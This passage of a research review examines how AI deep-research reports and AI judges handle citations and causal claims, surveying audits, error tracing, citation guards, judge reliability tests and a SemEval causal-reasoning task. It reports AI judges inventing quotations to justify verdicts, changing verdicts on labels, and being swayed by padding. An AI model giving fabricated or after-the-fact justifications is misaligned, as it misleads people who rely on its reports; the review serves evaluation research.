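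Venkit and colleagues report these results for the deep research systems, as of August 27, 2025:

| Measure (%) | GPT-5 | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| Relevant statements | 87.5 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Uncited sources | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 14.5 |
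| Unsupported statements | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 53.6 |
| Source necessity | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 50.3 |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 83.5 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 27.1 |

The paper summarizes citation accuracy as 40 to 80%. The low end appears to be Gemini's score, which is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31.4%, lower than any of the deep research systems.

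Some of these figures should be treated with caution. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or roughly six citations each. If 58% were accurate, three or four citations per report supported their statements, which is hard to reconcile with only 2.5% of relevant statements having any support. Averaging across reports may explain part of the gap. GPT-5 also scored exactly 87.5% on three measures with different denominators, which is an odd coincidence. Most of these systems probably did leave a large share of their statements unsupported, but their exact ranking may be wrong.

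The AI judge is another source of error. When people repeated 100 of its support checks, their labels had a correlation of only 0.62 with the judge's. Random mistakes would tend to average out over the audit's 80,000 or so checks, but a judge that consistently overrated the support for causal claims would bias every system's score upward. The judge's verdicts were "full", "partial" or "none", while the matrix records only yes or no, so the scores also depend on whether partial support counts as a yes.

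In other respects the design suits causal claims. It copies sentences unchanged, which keeps the word "because", and it never combines documents. The ferry's second link should fail. The audit would also count a sound conclusion as unsupported if it needed two documents.

The one-sidedness results matter for explanations because many of the debate questions ask "why" and presuppose an answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" In an example from Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5's deep research mode argued mainly for a ban on bottled water when asked why there should be one, and mainly against it when asked why there should not. Their test is lenient, counting an answer as two-sided if it contains a single opposing statement, but every deep research system still failed it on more than half of the debate questions.

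### Which part of the system made the mistake?

Deep research systems usually consist of several AI agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim can change at each step. A searcher might note that breakdowns and passenger losses happened in the same months, and the orchestrator might then write that one caused the other. A citation check on the final report would show the error but not which step introduced it.

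In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a method for tracing failed citation checks back through a chain of agents. They compare each sentence that fails the check with the material received by the agent that wrote it. If that agent represented its material correctly and kept the right citations, they repeat the test on the agent that supplied the material. They stop when they find an error or reach an original document.

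The method sorts errors into four types. A hallucination is a claim that goes beyond the agent's input. "Uncited input reliance" means the agent used material that already lacked a citation. "Uncited output" means the agent dropped the material's citation, as when one orchestrator repeated a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter without the link in its notes. "Insufficient citations" means the agent kept only some of the necessary citations. An invented causal connection would normally be a hallucination.

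They applied this to 20 questions and three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026:

| System | Citation recall | Share of final-report errors that arose at the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

In AI-Q, the orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researchers. It still accounted for most of the errors in the final report, presumably because many of the researchers' mistakes never reached it. Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's final errors and 95% of those in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

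Agents did best when they handled one document at a time. Mistakes affected 0.9% of MS-Agent's single-page summaries and 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts from single pages, but 62.0% of the summaries that AI-Q's search tool wrote from several pages at once. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that sentences combining documents need the closest checking. Invented causal links are likely to appear in those sentences too.

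On 50 sentences, the automatic method gave the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues also tried two repairs on AI-Q. One told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and the other gave it extracts from pages instead of the researchers' notes. Citation recall rose from about 65% to 70% with each, but the standard errors were three to four points, so the improvement could partly be luck.

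### Guarding against bad citations

The same report can get very different scores from different checkers. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on four open models' answers to scientific questions. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker.

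On 300 of the cited sentences, three of the checkers largely agreed about which citations were fine, but when one checker flagged a citation, another found support for it 60 to 80% of the time. So a statement like "5% of citations are unsupported" means little without the name of the checker.

A stricter checker can catch more unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones. Goo and colleagues tested all five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labeled. GPT-4o flagged 92% of the unsupported claims but passed only 46% of the supported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small model built for this task, flagged 54% of the unsupported claims and passed 90% of the supported ones. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 10 of which don't support their claims. At those rates, GPT-4o would catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 49 false alarms, while AttrScore-3B would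 catch about 5 and raise about 9.

The proposed remedy is a citation guard, a program that sits between the AI system and the reader. It checks each claim against the cited passage. If the passage doesn't support the claim, the guard searches for one that does and checks it before changing the citation. If it finds none, it leaves the sentence in place and marks the citation as unverified.

The guard also sets its threshold in a way that promises a minimum catch rate. The checker gives each citation a support score from 0 to 1. Goo and colleagues take a set of citations known to be unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of bad citations, given n known examples, they set the threshold at the score in position k:

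k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 known examples and a target of 90%, k is 90, so the guard flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. A new bad citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the guard has at least a 90% chance of flagging it.

A threshold catches new bad citations at the intended rate only if they resemble the ones used to set it. Goo and colleagues set theirs using mismatched passages from the same scientific papers, which were easy to reject. When they tested it on claims that people had labeled as unsupported, where the cited passage was on the right topic, a threshold meant to catch 90% caught 37%. Unsupported causal claims are probably closer to this harder kind, since the source often reports both the supposed cause and the effect. A threshold meant to catch them should therefore be set using examples of unsupported causal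 claims.

The search for a replacement passage carries a similar risk. By default, the guard ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, and on one test this put the right passage first 69% of the time. But a passage that refutes a claim shares about as many words with it as one that supports it. For the ferry's second link, the search could easily return document 3, where the union blames something else, and only the guard's checker could then catch the mismatch.

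### Rewriting a claim before checking it

Sentences with citations often combine a source's finding with the writer's own comment, or contain several claims. In "claim normalization", a method proposed by He and colleagues, a language model rewrites the sentence before the check. It keeps only the part that the citation is meant to support, rephrases that part to begin with "The study", and then joins all the remaining claims into one sentence with "and".

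To test this, three experts labeled 1,444 citations from research in library and information science, using six categories:

| Category | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The source is about something else | Major |
| Peripheral | The source covers the topic but does not make the claim | Major |
| Misreported | The source discusses the claim, but the citing sentence gets a value or interpretation wrong | Major |
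| Contradicted | The source states the opposite | Major |
| Partially supported | The claim goes further than the source does | Minor |
| Accurate | The source fully supports the claim | None |

By these definitions, an invented causal link would probably be "peripheral", and changing "may have contributed to" to "caused" would be only a minor error. But that change can matter a great deal in an answer to a "why" question.

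He and colleagues then compared 18 models at sorting citations into major error, minor error and accurate. They used macro F1, which weights the three labels equally and penalizes both misses and false alarms; a perfect score is 1. Their system, which rewrites claims and uses a language model to retrieve the evidence, raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.56 for smaller models trained on the task and from 0.47 to 0.56 for general language models. The best automated combinations reached 0.69 on a test set of 144 citations, so they still made many mistakes.

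The rewriting could also remove the causal link, which an evaluator of causal claims most needs to test. He and colleagues did not study this, but their procedure deletes implications that the citation doesn't support and joins what is left with "and". For example, "The breakdowns cut income" might become "The study reports that breakdowns rose and income fell", which documents 1 and 2 together support.

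Their results suggest that an evaluator can avoid this problem by searching for evidence with the rewritten claim but judging the original one, which keeps its "because". Most of the gain from rewriting came from finding better evidence. The language model that searched the source found 64% of the relevant sentences when it used the rewritten claim as its query, up from 50%. For the final verdict, general language models did about as well with the original sentence as with the automatic rewrite.

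### When a failed check only means a missing citation

A statement can fail a citation check even when the documents support it, if the answer cites the wrong document or too few. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, October 2026) measured how often this happens in reasoning written by people. The study used logic problems whose solutions list the premises behind each step. A language model translated each step into formal logic, and a solver tested whether the step followed from the premises cited for it.

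Of 1,305 steps, 230 did not follow from the premises they cited. Ansari and Liza then tested those 230 against all the premises in the problem, and 191 did follow. In one case, the premises state that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician and that he belonged to both the Prussian parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The solution correctly concludes that some German politician belonged to both, but it cites only the premise about membership and omits the premise that Schmidt was a German politician.

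The researchers examined the other 39 steps by hand and found 21 errors in human reasoning, 11 bad translations into logic and 7 mistakes in the dataset. So only 21 of the 230 failures, or 9%, were confirmed reasoning errors. The proportion may be quite different for causal claims in news or research, where the documents rarely contain everything needed to prove a conclusion.

Hirsch and colleagues similarly found that about 69% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were citation mistakes rather than hallucinations. In these cases, the agent had represented its material correctly but cited it badly, though the material itself could still have been wrong.

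An evaluator can distinguish missing citations from unsupported claims by rechecking every failed statement against all the documents the system had. In the ferry answer, "The ferry lost passengers" fails against documents 1 and 2 but passes once document 3 is included, so it needs a citation. "The breakdowns drove passengers away" fails both times, so the answer should drop it. The second check needs the same strict rule as the first. Otherwise, the extra documents give the judge more facts to combine into a causal link that no document reports.

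### How often do checkers catch a false causal link?

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies in this section gives a detection rate for causal links alone. Venkit, Hirsch, Goo, He and their colleagues all combine causal claims with every other kind of statement. A checker with a good overall score could be much worse at catching false causal links, and these results would not show it.

Older research on summaries did treat false connections as a separate category. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) studied programs that build a summary by copying sentences or parts of sentences from an article. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave their trash behind, and that an Indian army team planned a clean-up because of the trash. A summary left out the sentence about trash, so it falsely implied that the team planned the clean-up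 because most climbers fail, even though both remaining sentences came word for word from the article.

People labeled 1,600 such summaries. They found 63 in which a word such as "that" pointed to the wrong thing, as in the Everest case, and 18 that joined two passages falsely. Five automatic measures then in use were poor at finding either problem. For the false joins, the best had a correlation of 0.24 with the human labels, and three of the five were close to zero or below. For words that pointed to the wrong thing, none exceeded 0.12. A program the researchers wrote specifically for those words did better but found only 28 of 60 cases, with 4 false alarms.

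The 2024 study that split the Lufthansa sentence also has a category for wrongly linked sentences. It plots the scores each checker gave these errors and describes its own method as the best, but it does not calculate a detection rate from the plots. All of these checkers predate current AI judges, which may do much better.

An evaluator can measure how well a particular checker catches unsupported causal claims by taking a hundred sentences whose source documents report two events but no causal link between them. The evaluator writes each sentence twice, once with "after" and once with "because of". A good checker will pass the "after" version and flag the "because of" version.

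## Can AI judges see a missing step in a causal argument?

Long reports often give the evidence in one paragraph and the causal conclusion in another. Evaluators then have to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, as well as whether each sentence matches its citation. They often leave the first check to an AI judge, which has to notice when a step in the argument is missing.

### The parts of an argument

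The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into parts, and people who evaluate AI reports have borrowed his scheme. For the ferry answer's first claim, the parts are:

- Claim, the conclusion: the contractor caused the breakdowns.
- Grounds, the facts offered in support: the contractor started in January, and breakdowns rose in February.
- Warrant, the reasoning step that licenses the move from the grounds to the claim: when breakdowns rise soon after a change of contractor, the new contractor is usually to blame.
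- Qualifier, the strength of the claim: "probably", or "in part".
- Rebuttal, the circumstances in which the claim would fail: the boats were old, or February was stormy.

The AI's answer contains only the claim and the grounds. The grounds are accurate and correctly cited, so better citations wouldn't help. The weak part is the warrant, the missing premise discussed earlier.

An answer can leave out the warrant, the step that links its evidence to its conclusion, if that step can be derived. But an answer can also name the right cause without giving a complete argument for it. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions made under written rules, measures how often correct answers give incomplete reasons.

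*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an AI-written report on the market for cell lysis devices, which laboratories use to break cells open. The report attributes rising demand to the growth of the biomedical industry but doesn't explain which kinds of laboratory work grew, why that work needs more lysis, or why laboratories bought new machines. The researchers suggest adding the mechanism: a growing industry handles more samples and so has more cells to break open, existing machines reach capacity, and laboratories buy more.

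This repair makes the argument easier to check but no more faithful, because it replaces one unsupported causal link with four. A language model can write a plausible mechanism for almost anything, so each new link also needs support from the documents.

### How ReportLogic compares reports

*ReportLogic*, published in February 2026, is a benchmark for the quality of reasoning in deep research reports. A grader reads two reports on the same question and decides which one argues better, first on eight dimensions and then overall. The table also shows how closely human graders agreed (kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), first with one fixed definition of each dimension and then with a rubric written for each pair of reports.

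| Dimension | What the grader compares | Kappa, fixed definition | Kappa, rubric for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment and claim clarity | Whether the report answers the question with a clear main claim | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | Whether the sections build toward the conclusion | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | Whether figures, definitions and positions agree throughout | 0.35 | 0.42 |
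| Concept introduction and logical transition | Whether the report introduces ideas before relying on them | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Local coherence | Whether each paragraph follows from the one before | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Whether specific, relevant evidence backs the main claims | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Warrants and causal reasoning | Whether the report explains why the evidence supports the conclusion | 0.73 | 0.73 |
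| Qualifiers and counterpoints | Whether the report deals with uncertainty, exceptions and alternatives | 0.67 | 0.74 |

"Warrants and causal reasoning" covers several faults from the earlier sections. The grader looks for jumps in the reasoning, gaps in a causal chain and causal claims that run in an unlikely direction. The claim about the contractor should lose points here, and a report that listed industry growth, policy support and new technology as "drivers" of a market without explaining how any of them leads to a sale should too.

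The ferry answer should lose points under "Qualifiers and counterpoints" for ignoring the regulator. In one of the study's examples of a fault in this dimension, a finance report describes a new market infrastructure as a "potential" result of a technology that still faces significant challenges. In the faulty version, the same result is "inevitable" and only minor adjustments are expected.

Neither dimension tests faithfulness as this report defines it, because graders compare the reports with each other and don't check them against their sources. If both ferry reports left out the regulator, neither would lose on that point. The models that wrote the reports also had instructions to fill gaps in the retrieved documents from their own knowledge, so a report could win on causal reasoning with a mechanism that appears in none of its documents.

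### Why the rubric matters

A grader can't tell from a definition such as "complete reasoning" how much explanation is enough. Zhao, Huan and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write a rubric for each pair of reports, with a question about the specific topic, a good and a bad example, and a hint about what to look for. In a sample rubric on carbon taxes, the good example cites data from particular countries and explains how the tax changes firms' incentives, while the bad example only asserts that the tax works. Three trained experts checked each rubric before using it and could send back a bad one. They then compared each pair of reports independently, and the majority decided.

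On a sample of 200 pairs, agreement on the overall winner rose from a kappa of 0.37 without a rubric to 0.67 with fixed definitions and 0.71 with the tailored rubrics. Most of the gain thus came from defining the dimensions at all. The formula for kappa also makes the improvement look larger than it was:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two experts chose the same verdict (first report, second report or tie) 70% of the time without a rubric and 82% of the time with a tailored one. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, nearly doubled. Chance agreement, calculated backwards from the kappa formula, fell from about 53% to 37%, presumably because the experts spread their verdicts more evenly over the three options.

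Higher agreement doesn't guarantee better judgment. If a rubric points all three experts to the same passage, they will tend to agree even if the real fault is elsewhere. For warrants, the tailored rubric made no difference to agreement, so a carefully worded fixed definition may be enough for causal reasoning.

### How often judges agree with the experts

Zhao, Huan and colleagues tested 16 off-the-shelf models as judges. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the experts' winner twice, once with the reports in each order. On the deep research set of 102 pairs, agreement with the experts ranged from 43% for Qwen3-235B to 74% for Qwen3-Max. GPT-5 reached 63%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 62% and Gemini 3 Pro 55%. A judge the researchers trained for the task matched the experts on 74.5% of pairs, one pair more than Qwen3-Max.

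Scores also varied with the source of the questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 69% of the deep research pairs but only 34% of the pairs based on Quora questions. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's "thinking" mode cut its score on questions from the Chinese site Zhihu from 74% to 42%. Judges can struggle with simpler comparisons too. The DeepTRACE judge correlated only modestly with human labels.

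These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The larger problem for anyone evaluating causal explanations is that the scores are for overall verdicts, so a judge could agree with the experts about organization and evidence and still be poor at spotting a missing warrant.

### Judges that supply the missing step themselves

In the *ReportLogic* attack test, Gemini 2.5 Pro planted defects in 300 reports, one dimension at a time, for example by removing a warrant from a causal chain. Two annotators kept only the versions that had a noticeable defect limited to that dimension and were otherwise close to the original. A judge then compared each damaged version with its original, and failed if it preferred the damaged one on the affected dimension or called a tie.

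DeepSeek-V3 was the easiest to fool on almost every dimension. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max did much better. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was unusually prone to overlook missing warrants and breaks between paragraphs. Zhao, Huan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models fill in the missing step as they read, then grade the repaired argument. That may explain o3's results, but reasoning alone can't be the cause, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also reason before answering and were harder to fool. When o3 penalized a defect, it was better than most judges at confining the penalty to the right dimension.

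Other studies have found AI judges filling gaps in the same way. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concludes that something is "controlled" because it is operational and a dispenser, but omits the rule that operational dispensers are controlled. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models both accepted a faulty definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in the missing part of the definition in its reasoning, then marked the incomplete version correct.

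In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a necessary step from solutions to arithmetic problems and asked four small models, with up to 26 billion parameters, whether the answer followed. They accepted 78 to 99% of these solutions. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step, which suggests that invented facts are easier to detect than missing steps.

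Madiraju points out that passing a solution with a deleted step can be reasonable, since a reader can often work out the step from the rest. This is harder with causal arguments. Only one step fits between "three boxes of four" and "twelve", but several could fit between "a new contractor started" and "breakdowns rose". If a judge silently assumes that the contractor's work was careless, it makes the same mistake as the answer it is grading.

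### Length, "evidence" and an added "because"

Zhao, Huan and colleagues also changed how reports were presented while trying to keep the argument the same. Padding a report with repetition won judges' preference most consistently. Adding headings and numbering also worked to some extent, as did labeling existing statements as "evidence" without adding new evidence. Extra hedging had the least effect. Some judges are therefore likely to favor a long report with many statements labeled as evidence, even when it supports its causal claims no better than a short one.

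One of these manipulations rewrote implicit connections as explicit "because" statements. The researchers counted it as a change of presentation, but their published example arguably changes the argument. The original attributes a transformation in finance to technology, regulation and consumers, and then calls the period a break with the past. The rewrite says the period is a break with the past because those forces are acting together. Two people who had been told to reject new claims screened the rewrite and approved it, despite this new causal link.

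### When the verdict comes before the reasons

An AI judge can reach a verdict for one reason and write down another. Evaluators nevertheless often ask for an explanation and treat a sensible one as a sign that the verdict is sound.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small open models and pairs of summaries of nearly equal quality. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called more than 90 of them ties. Without labels, three of the models split their choices roughly evenly. When one summary was labeled as a language model's and the other as an older program's, the same three chose the "language model" summary in all 1,000 pairs. After the researchers swapped the labels, the judges still mostly chose the same summary, so the labels influenced the verdicts but did not fully determine them. When the researchers then revealed the correct labels,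 the five models changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases, though the summaries had not changed.

Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding barely reduced these reversals. A stricter procedure cut them to between 5 and 22%. It has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages they rely on, and gives no verdict.
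2. It scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and chooses a winner.

Under this procedure, the judges called most pairs a tie, which was usually right for these summaries. But a judge that called every pair a tie would look just as stable, so anyone using the procedure still has to check that the judge detects real faults.

Quotations help only if somebody checks them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports tests that replaced the page number in a legal citation with a wrong one. GPT-5 accepted some of these citations, and in about two-thirds of those cases it justified its verdict with wording that wasn't on the page. In one case, it attributed a principle about judging alleged misrepresentations in context to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. A text search can catch an invented quotation, but somebody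 has to read a real one to see whether it supports the causal link.

An AI judge may correctly note evidence for one side and still rule for the other. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges could decline to take a side. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side in 27 cases, and in 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. Such a verdict can be correct if the evidence for the chosen side is stronger. But an evaluator who receives a one-sided verdict on a cause should also read the judge's notes, which may contain the rival explanation.

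### How reliable are human experts?

An alternative is to ask people who know the subject. In *DeepFact* (March 2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well that works for deep research reports. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory and had AI systems write reports on questions the students had chosen within their own specialties. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid 143 whose correct labels they already knew, including 120 in which they had planted errors.

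Some of the planted errors were causal. One report described persistence as one of several factors associated with better listening scores in a foreign language. In the altered version, persistence was the primary factor determining the scores, and motivation and age had little influence. Other errors reversed cause and effect.

Working alone, the experts labeled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, so they must have accepted many planted errors. They were motivated to do well, since they knew that hidden tests affected their pay. Huang and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of the task, because a report can contain hundreds of claims and a single hard one can take hours to check.

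An AI system then checked the same claims. Wherever it disagreed with an expert, the expert compared the two sets of reasons and decided whether to change the label. After three rounds, each with a stronger system than the last, accuracy reached 90.9%.

In the first round, the AI system was right on about 73% of the hidden claims. Experts accepted its corrections of their own mistakes on 22% of all the claims and rejected its mistakes on another 13%. It misled them on only 3%. Together they were right on 80%, more than either alone. But both were wrong on 11%, and none of those labels improved. The procedure sends only disagreements to the expert, so an error both share can go unreviewed.

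Shared errors are a particular risk with causal claims because a plausible story may convince both the expert and the AI. AI judges can also share errors with each other, so it is unsafe to use one to validate another. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, found that AI judges agreed with each other far more than with trained annotators, and that they overrated the hardest step of the legal reasoning.

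*DeepFact* checks claims against the wider scientific literature, so its labels reflect whether a claim is true more than whether it is faithful to a fixed set of documents. Checking against six documents about a ferry should be easier, but the result is still a reason not to treat one expert's labels as an answer key.

### Testing a judge with broken and intact links

An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the faults, as in the test that replaces "after" with "because of", because the evaluator then knows the correct verdict in advance.

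In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) built a test of this kind for a different fault. The faulty answers cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. For each of 48 replaced standards, they wrote one faulty answer and several correct ones that looked similar. One correct answer cited the same old standard but was about a date before the replacement. Another cited an old standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A judge that rejects any answer citing an old standard will catch the faulty answers, but it will also reject these correct ones.

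They counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason. That precaution matters, because Claude Opus 4.5 complained about 19 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, though never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. A useful score for a judge is:

discrimination = share of faulty answers flagged − share of matched correct answers flagged

GPT-5.5 flagged 46 of 48 faulty answers and 8 of 48 answers that cited an updated but still valid standard, a difference of 79 percentage points. The difference would be zero for a judge that flagged every answer or none.

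For causal links, the evaluator can extend the "because of" test by changing the document instead of the answer. The starting point is a document that states a link and an answer that reports it correctly, preferably about events too obscure for the judge to know already. Each case then needs several versions:

| Version | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The document states the link, and the answer repeats it | Pass |
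| The same answer, but the document now reports only the two events | Flag: no support for the link |
| The same answer, but the document now says the cause "may have contributed" | Flag: too strong |
| The same answer, but the document now attributes the link to an interested party | Flag: missing attribution |
| The original document, with a longer answer that adds headings but no new claims | Pass |

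The answer stays the same in the first four versions, so a judge can't get them right by reacting to the answer's style. The set should also include causal links that can be derived from the sources, which the judge should pass. Otherwise a judge that rejects every inference would get a perfect score.

People should check the test cases before giving them to an AI judge. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) pairs a claim that its citation supports with a stronger claim that goes beyond the same citation, and it has useful rules for checking these pairs. Annotators discard a pair if the stronger claim also changes the event or date or adds an unrelated fact, or if the verdict depends on outside knowledge.

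The evaluator should report results separately for each kind of fault, since a judge may catch invented links but miss exaggerated ones. If a judge catches 85 of 100 cases of one kind, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

The test should also give the judge the same materials it will have in real use. Shah and colleagues found that giving judges an incomplete list of replacements made them worse, even though they could still read both documents. Of 24 faults missing from the list, the number GPT-5.5 caught fell from 23 to 9, and the number Gemini 3.1 Pro caught fell from 23 to 1. Warning the judges that the list might be incomplete raised these numbers to 23 and 22, but also brought back most of their earlier false alarms. Giving a judge a list of causal links already found in the documents could cause the same problem, so the test should include lists with known gaps.

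## How well do models find causes spread over many documents?

The checks described so far start from a finished explanation. Researchers have also tested the earlier step of finding causes in a large amount of text, and the results depend heavily on what the model has to produce. The best system scored 0.95 out of 1 at picking causes from a list of four. On the task of working out all the causal links in a long paper, the best model recovered about 30% of them.

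### Picking causes from a list

The competition that supplied the flood example, SemEval-2026 Task 12, has 2,831 questions on 60 news topics from 2016 to 2025. Each topic has about 20 documents, which total about 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The organizers deliberately added documents that share a topic's vocabulary but belong to a different story.

In one question, the event to be explained is the circulation on social media of videos of the assassination of Shinzo Abe, Japan's former prime minister. The options are that the gunman used a homemade gun, that security arrested him, that Abe took a government post in the early 2000s, and that a man fired twice at Abe. Only the last counts as a direct cause. Wrong options may be later events, events that share only names or keywords with the event to be explained, or background conditions. Some questions also include the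 option "None of the others are correct causes".

Cao and colleagues made the answer key in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 extracted events from the documents, and people removed the malformed ones.
2. GPT-4.5 arranged the events into timelines, which people checked. This left 865 events.
3. Every earlier event on a timeline became a candidate cause of each later one. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each pair from 0 to 100, and wide disagreement between them marked a pair as uncertain.
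4. Three people independently labeled the remaining pairs. The majority label stood, and the organizers dropped any pair that got three different labels.

The annotators' agreement of 0.51 is modest for an answer key. Dropping the most disputed pairs made the key more reliable but also removed the cases where the cause is hardest to settle, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a system handles those cases.

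Before the competition, the organizers tried three models on 200 questions, first with the full documents and then with timeline-style summaries written by Gemini 2.0:

| Model | Score with full documents (%) | Score with summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 70.4 |
| GLM-4 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.7 | 60.7 |

Every model did better with summaries, which suggests that irrelevant text was part of the difficulty. But Gemini may also have done some of the causal reasoning when it selected events for the summaries.

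### How the leading systems worked

Nineteen systems made the final table, with scores from 0.30 to 0.95. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from the National Technical University of Athens, which works in three stages. It first links documents with similar content and follows the links outward from the few that best match the question, leaving out the documents it can't reach, about 27% of the total. A language model then comments on each option before choosing. Finally, a program applies eight rules that make the answers consistent with each other.

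The rules made the biggest difference. On the test questions, they raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.904 to 0.952, recovering half of the points it had lost. Filtering the documents added less than 0.01 for the strongest models on the development questions.

These rules exploit the way the organizers built the questions. More than a fifth of the questions list the same option twice, and several questions are often about the same event. If the model accepts an option in one place, a rule makes it accept the same option everywhere else. That is fair in a competition, but a system reading six documents about a ferry has no duplicate options to compare. A better estimate of what models achieved by reading is 0.90 to 0.91, the range for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without the rules. The models may also have remembered some of the answers, since these were major news stories.

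Other teams scored nearly as well with different methods. Terao and Tachioka (2026), in *d-itlab at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, scored 0.91 by judging each option separately with increasingly strict checks. They combined those verdicts with a measure of how unlikely each option's wording was according to the model. Another team scored 0.90 by selecting evidence and then training a 32-billion-parameter model on the task.

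Two more systems scored 0.88. In *KDW at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) extracted the evidence as a graph and trained a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning. The other team trained GPT-4.1-mini on the questions with the options shuffled.

Cao and colleagues note that many teams made their systems reluctant to choose doubtful options. The scoring gave them a good reason.

### Why it pays to name one cause

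An answer earns 1 point if it names exactly the right set of causes, 0.5 if it names only correct causes but misses some, and 0 if it includes any wrong option.

Suppose a system is certain that A is a cause and thinks B is also a cause with probability p. It knows the other two options are wrong. Its average scores are:

naming A alone = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.5 = 1 − p/2

naming A and B = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

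Naming B raises the expected score only if p is greater than 1 − p/2, that is, if p exceeds 2/3. If p is 0.6, naming A alone scores 0.70 on average and naming both scores 0.60, so the system does better by leaving out a cause that is more likely right than wrong. If the competition had marked each option separately, naming B would have raised the expected score as soon as p passed 1/2.

The rule favors a one-cause answer more strongly when more causes are in doubt. Suppose B and C each have an independent probability p of being correct. Naming A alone scores 1 if both are wrong and 0.5 otherwise, while naming all three scores p² on average. Naming all three has the higher average score only if p exceeds √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Naming A and one of the others never has a higher average score than naming A alone.

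The mix of test questions adds to the effect, because only 18.3% have more than one correct option. A system that always named exactly one correct cause would score 0.817 + 0.183 × 0.5, or about 0.91, which matches the scores of the best single models before the consistency rules were applied. On the development questions, where 47.5% have several correct options, the same strategy would score 0.76.

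Results on the development questions show how much the test scores could hide:

| Model | Exact answers, one correct option (%) | Exact answers, several correct options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.2 | 63.7 |

### Do models prefer a single cause?

Karafyllis and colleagues ran 14 models on the 400 development questions and counted 1,389 answers with too few causes and 52 with too many. No model found the exact set on 42 of the questions. On those questions, the models named an average of 1.2 options, while the answer key had an average of 2.4.

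Most of the 42 failures fit one of three patterns:

- Part of a chain (18 questions): the key accepts three linked events from South Korea's martial law crisis, and all 14 models chose only one of them.
- The latest step (11 questions): models explained events after Brexit by the vote to leave but not by the decision to hold a referendum.
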